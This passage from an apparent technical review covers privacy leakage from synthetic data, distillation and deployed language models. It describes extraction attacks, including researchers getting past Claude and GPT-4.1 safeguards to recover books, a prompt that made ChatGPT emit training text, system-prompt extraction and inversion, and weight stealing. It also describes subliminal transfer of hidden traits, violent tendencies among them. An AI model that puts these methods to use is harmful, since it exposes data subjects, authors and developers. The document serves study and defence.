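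The results for strange canaries at ten repetitions seem to contradict Meeus and colleagues, who found that very improbable text left almost no trace. Several differences could explain this. The Google generator could choose any word, however unlikely. It also received the same prompt for canaries and ordinary emails, and the canaries shared a placeholder subject line that it could learn to reproduce. If it had copied the mix of its training data exactly, about 6,400 of the 100,000 synthetic emails would have resembled canaries. That alone would not reveal which canaries were in the source data, because the control set was built the same way. But it would give the canaries' contents more chances to appear than the contents of a single strange email in a real collection would have.

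The researchers also tested whether the attack model could reconstruct text, by giving it the first 50 tokens of a canary and having it predict the last ten. They counted the endings that were exactly or nearly right and subtracted the number it got right for the control canaries, since ordinary language patterns make some endings predictable. The attack model completed significantly more of the inserted canaries than the controls, although it had trained only on synthetic emails. Canaries written at a temperature of 0.8 were the easiest to reconstruct, probably because a model that always picks the most likely next word rarely produces an improbable ending. An attacker who already has the beginning of a private email may therefore be able to recover more of it from synthetic text.

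The study used only one collection of emails and one size of synthetic dataset. It did not test the attack on a release of 1,000 or ten million emails.

### How much protection comes from withholding the generator

Both studies found that releasing only the synthetic text gives considerable protection. Meeus and colleagues varied the number of copies of each canary until attacks on the text matched attacks on the generator. Attacks on the text detected a canary that appeared 16 times about as well as attacks on the generator detected one that appeared twice. At low false positive rates, 16 copies in an attack on the text were comparable to one copy in an attack on the generator.

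Mitchell and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the same kind of test on the generator and the attack model. With access to the generator, they could identify the most unusual model-written canaries perfectly after ten repetitions. From the synthetic emails, they identified at most a third of any type of canary at a 1% false positive rate.

But the size of the gap depends on the attack. On the same emails, replacing the bigram attack with the attack model raised μ from 0.16 to 2.50 for canaries written at a temperature of 2. An auditor who used only the bigram attack would have concluded the text was almost harmless. Better attacks may narrow the gap further.

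Differential privacy limits leakage more dependably. When Meeus and colleagues fine-tuned their generators with an epsilon of 8, the bigram attack's AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.52, and the synthetic film reviews remained as useful as before. This test was less demanding than it sounds, though, because it used improbable canaries, which the attack struggled to detect even without differential privacy, with an AUC of only 0.62 on film reviews, 0.65 on news and 0.53 on SNLI.

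Mitchell and colleagues tested differential privacy only on a smaller generator, Gemma 3 1B, and attacked the generator instead of its text. Each canary appeared once. They added so little noise that the formal guarantee, a μ of about 13,000, was meaningless. Even so, the noise greatly reduced measured leakage when they stopped training early. When they trained for longer, to match the performance of a generator trained without differential privacy, only the model-written canaries produced a μ above 1.35, so an audit using any of the older canary designs would have missed this leakage.

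Canaries must also suit the generator. When the researchers fine-tuned only a small number of parameters in Gemma 3 1B, it memorised fairly ordinary canaries best. With more trainable parameters, it memorised stranger ones, and when they fine-tuned the whole model, it memorised even random tokens. An auditor who uses the same canaries for every generator could therefore wrongly judge a model safe because the canaries were unsuitable for it.

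### Real records that appear only once

Repeated canaries show what could happen to a secret that recurs in many documents, such as an account number, but most private documents occur only once. *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark for private text generators, tested natural records with a method based on short word sequences. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) went further in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, computing 32 scores for real records that appeared once.

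The researchers used four small datasets of 604 to 5,102 records each. These contained hospital discharge summaries, social-media posts about the side effects of drugs, financial news and European Union legislation. For each combination of dataset and generator, they made 100 synthetic files and tried to tell which source datasets had included a given record. The main targets were outliers.

Against Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, fine-tuned without differential privacy, the best AUC was between 0.79 and 0.83 on three of the datasets. At a false positive rate of at most 5%, the attack identified 34% to 61% of the members. An attacker who had only the synthetic file did almost as well as one who also had similar real data. Discharge summaries were harder to attack, with an AUC of 0.64, but this rose to 0.77 for patients with unusual combinations of diagnoses.

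Choosing the best of 32 scores after seeing the results makes an attack look stronger, so Sun and colleagues also tested an attack that combined scores without seeing the evaluation data. It reached 0.76 to 0.79 on the same three datasets. One copy was probably enough because the datasets were so small. A clinic with a small collection of notes may therefore face a greater risk than the Enron results suggest.

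No single type of evidence worked best on every dataset. On the three vulnerable datasets, DOMIAS, the density comparison developed for tables, did better than Meeus and colleagues' attacks when applied to embeddings of the text. For the EU legislation, DOMIAS had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for their attacks. An auditor who uses only word pairs could miss leakage in the text's meaning.

With differential privacy, the best AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.65. This is weak evidence for the remaining leakage that Sun and colleagues infer, because each test had only about 50 members and 50 non-members, and the best of 32 uninformative scores could reach about 0.6 by chance. The AUC was also around 0.6 for two generators that used the private text without fine-tuning on it, which is weak evidence of leakage for the same reason.

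Without differential privacy, outliers were slightly harder to detect than random records in two of the three datasets where the researchers compared them. In the third, the EU legislation, outliers were clearly easier to detect. When the researchers mixed outliers and random records in one test, the attack identified 50% of the outliers but only 12% of the random records at a 5% false positive rate.

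The researchers also checked whether a record's length, unusualness, rare phrases, near-duplicates, or names and numbers predicted how much it leaked. None was a useful predictor, and the records that leaked most from one generator did not reliably leak most from another. The groups were small enough that a moderate relationship could have gone undetected, so better predictors may exist. Until someone finds one, deleting the most unusual-looking documents cannot replace testing the synthetic text itself.

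## What models trained on synthetic data still reveal

A data holder can release only the downstream model and withhold both the generator and the synthetic data. In the hospital example, clinics would receive only the diagnostic tool. The tool can contain no more information about the patients than the synthetic file did, and perhaps much less. But experiments on images and text show that a model can reveal whose data trained the generator, even if the model itself never trained on a real record.

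### Four substitutes for a private image collection

Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, gave wrong labels to 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A classifier can usually learn a wrong label only by memorising the image, so these 500 stand in for the most vulnerable people in a dataset. For most methods, they trained 32 models, and each mislabelled image was in the source data for 16 of them. The attacker saw only the finished classifier and used shadow models to judge whether each image had been in the source data.

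They tested four ways of replacing the original training set:

- Coreset selection keeps a subset of the real images and discards the rest.
- Dataset distillation takes a small set of images and adjusts their pixels until training on them has much the same effect as training on the full collection.
- Data-free distillation trains a "teacher" classifier on the real images, generates new images to suit it, and trains a "student" classifier to copy the teacher's answers on them.
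- Diffusion synthesis fine-tunes Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, on the private images and trains a classifier on its output.

The table gives the main results, along with two classifiers trained on the real images with added noise.

| Training method | Test accuracy | True positives at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 94.8% | 100% |
| Coreset of 20,000 real images | 92.6% | 72.9% |
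| Data-free distillation | 92.1% | 43.4% |
| Diffusion synthesis | 82.6% | 12.7% |
| Distribution matching, starting from private images | 84.3% | 18.0% |
| Distribution matching, starting from noise | 72.5% | 0.24% |
| Trajectory matching, starting from private images | 81.8% | 1.5% |
| Trajectory matching, starting from other public images | 80.4% | 0.18% |
| Real images with noise, 16 passes through the data | 90.4% | 9.3% |
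| Real images with noise, 4 passes through the data | 83.3% | 0.40% |

Distribution matching is a form of dataset distillation that adjusts synthetic images until their average features match those of the real ones. Almost all of its leakage came from the private images used as starting points. The researchers made 10,000 synthetic images, so about a fifth of the private images were used this way. The attack detected 89% of the mislabelled images among them, but only 0.16% of the other mislabelled images, which is close to guessing. Together, these give the overall rate of about 18% in the table. Starting from noise instead removed nearly all the leakage but lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points.

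The coreset leaked because the classifier trained directly on real images. The selection method also favoured images that a model tends to forget during training, so it picked 74% of the mislabelled ones, compared with about 40% for random selection. Some ordinary images that were safe in the full collection became much easier to detect in the smaller set.

Data-free distillation is more surprising, because the student never saw a private image. In one example, a generated image looked nothing like a mislabelled private one, but the teacher's scores for the two across the ten classes had a correlation of nearly 0.999. By copying the teacher's scores for the generated image, the student learned part of what the teacher had memorised about the private one. The teacher gave every mislabelled image its wrong label, but the student did so for only 5% of them, so this would be easy to miss. The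 attack still detected 43% of these images, because the student's score for the wrong label was higher than it would otherwise have been.

### When the attack fails but the images match

Trajectory matching, another form of dataset distillation, produced the opposite result. It trains a model on the private images, records how the weights change, and adjusts the synthetic images until training on them changes the weights similarly. When Zhao and Zhang used private images as the starting point for the synthetic ones, the finished images looked almost identical to the originals, but the attack on the classifier detected only 1.5% of the mislabelled images.

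They suggest that the adjustments act like an unusual distortion of each photograph. The classifier memorises a distorted photograph of a cat with its wrong label, "dog", but still recognises the original as a cat, just as it would if it had never trained on that picture. The attack tested the original with ordinary changes such as flips and shifts, so it missed what the classifier had memorised.

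Zhao and Zhang conclude that the method entirely compromises the privacy of the images. That is true if anyone sees the synthetic images, but the attack was on the classifier, which is a separate release. A low attack score on the classifier doesn't measure how safe the images behind it are. Even for the classifier, the score is only a lower bound on leakage, since an attacker who could imitate the distortion might do much better. Protection against membership inference implies protection against reconstruction only if it holds against every attack on the same release, which one failed attack cannot show. When the researchers started from public images instead, they found no obvious visual resemblance to the private ones, and the attack still performed close to guessing.

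### Diffusion models and training with noise

The table's 12.7% figure for diffusion synthesis comes from a version that gives the generator a private image along with a text prompt. Each output keeps the label of the image it came from, even if that label is wrong. When the generator received only text, the attack did little better than guessing.

This is less reassuring than it seems. Zhao and Zhang tested vulnerability with mislabelled images, but generating from text alone breaks the link between an image and its wrong label. A generator might still memorise an unusual, correctly labelled photograph, which this test would not detect. They also used only 16 shadow models for the diffusion experiments because of the cost.

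Adding noise while training directly on the real images balanced privacy and accuracy better than most of the substitutes. The noisy classifier trained for four passes was slightly more accurate than the one trained on diffusion images and leaked far less. It took less than half the computing time of ordinary training, whereas the diffusion method took 385 times as long. Trajectory matching from public images came closest. It leaked slightly less and was slightly less accurate, but it took about 100 times as long as the four passes with noise.

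The noise came from the standard method of differentially private training, but there was too little to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. Epsilon was about 44 million for four passes and 180 million for 16. The comparison shows that a little noise works well against this attack, but a better attack might still succeed.

### A classifier trained on synthetic protest images

*Protecting and Preserving Protest Dynamics for Responsible Analysis* applies the same idea to pictures that could endanger people. Its generator trained on about 33,000 social-media images, some showing protests, and produced one synthetic image for each real label. A classifier trained on the synthetic images detects protests and estimates how violent they are.

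An attacker who could only query the classifier trained on synthetic images was right 53.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% against a classifier trained on the real images. An attacker with the classifier's weights and some of the private images had an AUC of 0.733 against the first classifier and 0.794 against the second. Replacing the real images with synthetic ones seems to have helped only modestly against this stronger attacker.

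Even these figures are hard to interpret. Half the images in the attack came from the protest dataset and half from a separate collection of news images, so an attack could score well by telling the two collections apart, without detecting whether an image was used in training. A better test would draw the images that were not used in training from the same dataset. The study also gives no true positive rates at low false positive rates, so readers cannot tell whether a few protesters were much more exposed than the rest.

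### Generated images can expose the real ones beside them

If the company enlarges a training set of its own patient records with synthetic ones, it may increase the risk to its patients rather than dilute it. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *When T2I Synthetic Data Backfires*, found that adding text-to-image ("T2I") output to real photographs can increase the risk to the real data.

One study trained classifiers on 100 real images per class, with or without 400 generated ones. On 100 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, one attack detected 12.0% of the real training images at a false positive rate of 0.1% when the classifier was trained only on real images. When images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were added, the attack detected 21.2%.

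Generated images share subtle artefacts, so they resemble one another more than real photographs do. When they outnumber the real photographs four to one, they largely determine what a typical image in the class looks like. The real photographs then become unusual examples, and a classifier has to memorise them to fit them, much as it has to memorise rare subgroups in Feldman's theory.

Part of this is simple geometry. Represent each image as a point, and let δ be the distance between the average real image and the average generated image in a class. If there are λ generated images for each real one, the centre of the combined class lies λ/(1 + λ) of the way from the real average to the generated one. The average squared distance of the real images from the centre of their class therefore grows by

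(λ / (1 + λ))² × δ².

With four generated images for each real one, the centre moves 80% of the way and the increase is 0.64δ².

The link between distance and memorisation is less certain. In a theorem by Li and colleagues, memorisation always rises when δ is above zero, but the theorem treats real and generated images as separate subgroups. In practice, adding generated images also reduces overfitting, which can outweigh the rise in memorisation. With a fine-tuned version of another generator, Flux-mini, δ was smaller, and in one experiment the attack's AUC was two percentage points lower than with the real images alone.

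To separate the two effects, the researchers also trained classifiers with enough extra real images to match the accuracy of the mixed training. Attacks on the original real images were less successful against these classifiers in every setting. On the 100 ImageNet classes, the true positive rate was 7.9%, versus 21.2% for the mixture. Adding real data therefore exposes each person less than adding synthetic data, but it also puts more people in the training set.

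Li and colleagues propose a quick check to run before mixing real images with synthetic ones. It scores each class by how widely its real images are spread and how densely they cluster. In tests with Stable Diffusion, classes that scored above about 0.15 mostly leaked more after mixing, and those below it mostly leaked less. But the check has a serious weakness because it doesn't account for which generator made the synthetic images. In one experiment, the same real images leaked slightly more when mixed with Stable Diffusion's output and less when mixed with Flux-mini's.

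A malicious supplier could also widen the gap deliberately. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion so that its pictures of one celebrity always included a feature that was rare in the real photographs, such as a hat or sunglasses. The true positive rate for that person's photographs rose from 4% with the ordinary generator to 26% with the fine-tuned one. These rates are based on 100 training images, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. The classifier still became more accurate, so its developer would have had no obvious reason to suspect the generator.

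### Teachers and students

Distillation means training a student model to copy a teacher model. Developers use it to build smaller and cheaper models, and some researchers have proposed it as a privacy defence, because the student learns about the teacher's data only through the teacher's answers.

Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, showed that distillation gives limited protection to the teacher's training data. They trained teachers and students on separate data and attacked the students. On average, these attacks were less successful than attacks on the teachers, but many examples gained almost no protection. In the Texas hospital data, attack accuracy fell by less than four percentage points for 5% of the records.

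The researchers then tried to infer membership without querying any model on the target image. For one target, a picture of a red parrot, the attack used predictions for ten other images and was right 73% of the time about whether the parrot was in the teacher's training data. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The others included objects with similar red hues, which the teacher rated as slightly more bird-like if it had trained on the parrot. The attack needed 4,000 shadow models, and across the CIFAR-10 images it detected only about 0.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%. It matters more as an explanation of how traces reach the student than as a practical threat.

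The attack on the finished student worked better than the attack on the teacher's answers, even though those answers were the student's only source of information about the teacher's data. Training made the traces of that data easier to find, as it did when Mitchell and colleagues trained a model on synthetic emails to detect canaries. A downstream model can therefore be easier to attack than the synthetic data it was trained on, even when it contains less information.

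### Which memorised text survives

A student language model may repeat private text that its teacher memorised. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million passages from the web, then trained students with 1.4 billion parameters. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

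The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages. A small model fine-tuned on them in the usual way memorised 0.17%, and a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token memorised only 0.07%. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary small model had not, the student memorised 18. But the student also trained on the original passages, so the result shows the effect of the training method, not the effect of withholding private text.

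A second kind of student is closer to a downstream model trained on synthetic text. Borkar and colleagues gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage, had it write the rest, and trained the student on the results. This student also memorised 0.07%, but it memorised 50 passages that the ordinary small model had not, 2.7 times as many as the other student. Whenever the teacher had memorised a passage, its output contained an exact copy of the next 50 tokens. The student trained on roughly 3,300 such copies and could reproduce fewer than a quarter of them, while someone who had the synthetic text could have read them all.

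Most of what the first student memorised was text that compresses well, which the ordinary small model had usually memorised too. Borkar and colleagues could identify these passages almost perfectly before training the student. When they removed all 706 of these passages from the training data, a new student memorised only four passages. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, could not predict which records would leak from synthetic text. However, reproducing 50 tokens exactly is a much narrower kind of leakage than membership, and a student that repeats almost nothing could still reveal who was in the data.

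Distillation does not always reduce copying. Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained student models for machine translation on real source sentences and a teacher's translations of them (*Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*). The students reproduced 3.4% more of the original human translations than models of the same size trained directly on those translations. The students had seen only about 18% of the human translations, the ones the teacher had reproduced.

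The student models were also 57% more likely to show a stronger form of memorisation, in which a model produces the full translation from at most three-quarters of the source sentence. For example, one student was given only the Polish for "Trinidad and Tobago national team" and added the missing word "football".

The two studies are hard to reconcile. Borkar and colleagues argue that ordinary training forces a small model to memorise text that is difficult for it, whereas matching a teacher's probabilities lets it remain uncertain. That doesn't explain why their student trained on teacher-written text memorised just as little. The studies used different tasks and measures, and the translation students received every real source sentence in full. A data holder should therefore test its own student instead of assuming that distillation has removed the private text.

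### Traits that pass through unrelated data

These traces all concern particular images or texts, but a student can also acquire a general trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues reported this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026).

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic design. The experimenters instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a student model on the output, which never mentions cats. The student sometimes shows a preference for cats anyway, and may answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect!" According to Hughes, in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, models can also pick up violent tendencies from training data that contains no references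 to violence.

The teacher and student have to start from the same model, and Nature Asia gives the example of GPT-4.1 teaching GPT-4.1. Its summary adds that the mechanism is still unclear, but a simple calculation suggests why the starting weights matter. Suppose the hospital and the company both start from a public model with weights w, and training on patient records moves the generator's weights to w + Δ. If Δ is small, the generator's numerical outputs change by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. The company now trains its own copy, still at w, to match those outputs. If it minimises the squared error, its first small step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, and

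Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The step is therefore always within 90 degrees of Δ, whatever the outputs are about. A model with different starting weights has a different J, so training on the same outputs need not move it in a similar direction.

The calculation covers only one step, with access to the generator's exact numerical outputs, so it does not predict how strong the effect will be in practice. Experiments have found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and in some smaller open models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small number of parameters. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure, so that explanation is hard to check for the GPT models.

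The most important implication for private records is that reading or filtering synthetic data cannot show that it carries nothing hidden. But a patient's history is very different from the traits in the study. Those were general, from favourite animals and trees to violent tendencies, and a general trait can slightly influence every sequence a teacher writes. A medical history contains many specific facts, and one patient contributes only a tiny part of Δ. The company could probably avoid this effect by starting from a different public model, but its model would still learn any personal details that appear plainly in the synthetic records.

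## What outsiders have recovered from released models

Developers of released chatbots and image generators usually keep their training data secret, so outsiders who attack these models can't check their guesses against it, as researchers who train their own generator can. Outsiders instead have to find a real document or picture that matches the output too closely for coincidence. Researchers have done this for web pages, photographs and a few entire novels. Others have recovered parts of the models themselves, or copied a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk.

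### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Nicholas Carlini and other researchers gave an early demonstration in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and searched the web for passages it seemed to have memorised. They confirmed that it had memorised about 600, some of which contained people's names and contact details. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues calculate that these passages were only about 0.00001% of the training data, and show that the figure was so low mainly because people had to check each passage by hand.

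Carlini and others then attacked Stable Diffusion in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in its training data and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in total. The output included near copies of about 100 training images, some of them photographs of real people. That is a very low rate, especially since the researchers chose images the model was likely to have memorised.

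Nasr and colleagues checked text automatically, counting a passage as extracted only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched the training data. To check that this was long enough, they looked for overlaps between one large training set and news articles written after it was created. Apart from quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens. They then generated a billion tokens with each of nine open models whose training data is public. Each model reproduced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token passages. They extracted more than 30 million from one model by generating 500 times as much text.

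ChatGPT at first appeared to reveal almost none of its training data, but researchers then found a type of prompt that made it abandon its conversational style and produce training text 150 times as often. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 passages that matched text in a nine-terabyte collection from the web. The prompt did not work on any other commercial model they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. The attack showed that training ChatGPT to act as an assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

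### Entire books from a few models

Books are convenient for testing memorisation because researchers can get the original text and chance cannot explain a long match. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 publicly downloadable models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position, they gave the model 50 tokens of the book and calculated the probability that it would write the next 50 exactly.

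The researchers counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. To reach that threshold, a model must give each of the 50 tokens a probability of about 87% on average. When the researchers ran the same test on books published after the models were trained, only copyright notices and popular quotations passed.

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce passages covering 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with a probability of at least 1%, and passages covering 43% of it with a probability of at least 50%. For *Sandman Slim*, whose author sued Meta, both figures were below 0.4%. The model's extraction rate for random passages from the large book collection the researchers used was about 0.6%. As with patient records, a low average can hide a few cases of complete exposure. Cooper and colleagues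 later had the model write out almost the whole Harry Potter book from its first few words.

Companies that sell access to their models add safeguards against this kind of copying. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four such models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text straight away, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers got around their safeguards. The table shows each model's best run on the first Harry Potter book.

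| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a fair ranking. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may have memorised later chapters too. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less, although Claude also reproduced nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. A novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, yielded nothing. Newer models have since replaced these four, and the results do not show how much the replacements would reveal.

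The books that researchers recovered in full are famous, and passages from them probably appeared many times in the training data. Recovering *Harry Potter* is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could recover a private document that appeared only once, although, as Feldman argued, models may need to memorise some rare examples to be accurate.

### How long a match has to be

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave the models summaries of 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, though such figures depend heavily on how a match is defined. Fine-tuning only on novels by Haruki Murakami was enough to make the models reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

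In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026), who worked on both earlier book studies, disputes the headline figure. Liu and colleagues counted any run of five matching words, whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. They also generated 100 passages for every excerpt, roughly 100 times as much text as the book contains, and counted a word as recovered if any passage matched it. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" can easily match by chance in that much text. The summaries were half as long as the original excerpts and followed the same order, so they may also have revealed some of the wording.

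*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) demonstrates the second problem with a simple test. If a prompt contains the text, a capable model can repeat it equally well whether or not the text was in its training data. The test has to include similar text that cannot have been in the training data, or a high success rate is little evidence of memorization.

Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports much of Cooper's criticism. When they fine-tuned models on one author and tested them on others, the models covered an average of 48.5% of each book. About 77% of that came from runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% from runs of more than 50. By the stricter standard, the models therefore reproduced roughly 3% of an average book. The long matches are still evidence of memorisation. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words, and the longest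 single run from any model was over 460 words.

When the researchers fine-tuned on machine-written stories instead of real novels and tested on the same book, they found almost no long matches, so the summaries alone can't explain the long matches. Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on real novels, which the models had probably seen before, reactivates text the models memorised in their original training.

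### Post-training data from open models

After training a language model on a huge amount of text, developers post-train it on smaller collections of questions and answers, which teach it to follow instructions, solve mathematical problems and refuse dangerous requests. A good collection is a valuable trade secret. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can reproduce close versions of the examples used to post-train it.

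Special markers in a conversation show a chat model where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. Developers generally introduce these markers in post-training, so the model associates them with post-training data. Barbero and colleagues gave OLMo 2 13B, an open model with published training data, only the markers that normally come before a user's question. The model then made up a question and answered it. They collected a million such samples and, for each one, looked for the most similar of the 939,000 examples in the first stage of post-training.

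Comparing texts character by character identified almost none of the samples as memorised. Comparing embeddings, which represent meaning, identified at least ten times as many matches. In one example, the model reproduced an arithmetic question and its explanation but changed all four wrong answer options. The character score was 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9, whereas the embedding score was 0.99. The copy would be just as useful to a competitor as training material.

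Matching by meaning can produce matches without memorisation, because a model that had learned only what school arithmetic questions are like would also write some that resemble real ones. Barbero and colleagues chose their threshold of 0.95 by reading examples, and compared the samples only with the training data. Also comparing the samples with similar questions the model had never seen, as Amin and colleagues do in their audit, would show how many of the matches come from memorisation. The markers did raise the average similarity to the nearest training example, from 0.857 to 0.892.

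The researchers also tested whether the samples could replace the original data. They filtered the samples with Gemini 2.5 and post-trained the smaller OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 of them. The table compares its scores, in percentages, with those of the same model post-trained on the original data.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 49.4 | 51.6 |
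| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| PopQA | Facts about people and things | 25.3 | 24.9 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 66.2 | 50.3 |
| DROP | Reading and arithmetic | 59.5 | 59.2 |

The extracted data did about as well as the original data, or better, on six of the eight benchmarks. It was much worse for following instructions, probably because the model generated too few examples of that kind, and somewhat worse for competition mathematics. The extracted samples were also shorter, totaling 850 million tokens compared with 1.3 billion in the original.

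Barbero and colleagues repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and receives a reward for correct answers. They had not expected this to make a model memorise the problems, because the reward depends only on the answers. But a model trained this way reproduced some of its training problems word for word. The researchers then trained a model on 57,000 mathematical problems, extracted the same number of problems from it, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those. The fresh copy did about as well as the first model on four mathematical benchmarks.

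Distillation indirectly uses the teacher's training data. Suppose a developer pays experts to write 50,000 mathematical problems and post-trains a model on them. A competitor who trains on that model's outputs will receive near copies of some of the problems without seeing the original collection. If the post-training data included customers' conversations, parts of them could reach the competitor's model in the same way.

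The attack does not work directly on closed models, because the company's servers add the markers and users can't send a conversation without a question. An attacker would have to make ordinary text act like the markers. Other research suggests this may be possible, but Barbero and colleagues did not try it. In ordinary distillation, the competitor chooses the questions, which may bring out fewer of the original questions.

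### Hidden instructions and weights

Many AI products combine a general model with hidden instructions from the company that built the product. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2024) tested 11 models and found that simple requests often made them reveal these instructions. The researchers could usually tell real instructions from invented ones by checking whether different requests produced the same text.

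An attacker may be able to recover a model's hidden instructions without asking for them. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024), Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained a second model to reconstruct hidden instructions from answers to ordinary questions. A filter that stops a product from repeating its instructions would not prevent this, because the answers don't have to contain them.

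Weights are much harder to recover, but Carlini and other researchers obtained one complete layer from commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A language model's last step multiplies a list of d internal numbers, h, by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = W h.

If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and d is 2,048, each list of scores contains 50,000 numbers but depends on only 2,048. An attacker who collects 3,000 lists will find that at most 2,048 of them are linearly independent, which reveals d. The lists also determine W up to an unknown d × d matrix G, because replacing W with WG and h with G⁻¹h leaves every score unchanged. Pierquin and colleagues use a similar ambiguity to prove that synthetic records do not reveal which linear generator produced them.

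The researchers recovered this layer from two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The attack did not reveal the weights in the models' many other layers. It required numerical information about the scores, which a file of synthetic text does not contain. OpenAI and Google later changed their services to make the attack harder.

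### Copying abilities in bulk

A competitor who wants a model's abilities usually doesn't need its weights. In 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than $500 to generate 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model. They used these to turn LLaMA, a Meta model, into an assistant called Alpaca.

How much such copies learn depends on the training examples. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers imitated its style well enough to impress human judges, but barely improved at tasks the examples did not cover. Copies seem to learn more from written-out reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that smaller open models became much better at mathematics after training on about 800,000 samples from its R1 model.

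In February 2026, the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Main abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive answers |
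| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |

Anthropic could observe the traffic directly and saw nearly identical prompts arriving from many accounts, with coordinated timing and shared payment methods. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model, almost half of the traffic from the accounts it attributes to MiniMax shifted to that model within 24 hours.

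Anthropic inferred who was behind the accounts from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and that metadata from Moonshot's requests matched senior employees' public profiles. Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly by the time its article appeared.

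How much the answers contributed to the finished Chinese models is even less certain. Anthropic could see which answers it sent but not how anyone used them. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the total and far fewer than the 800,000 samples it used to train smaller models on R1's output. They may have been valuable, especially for grading other models' answers, but the number alone does not show that DeepSeek depended on them.

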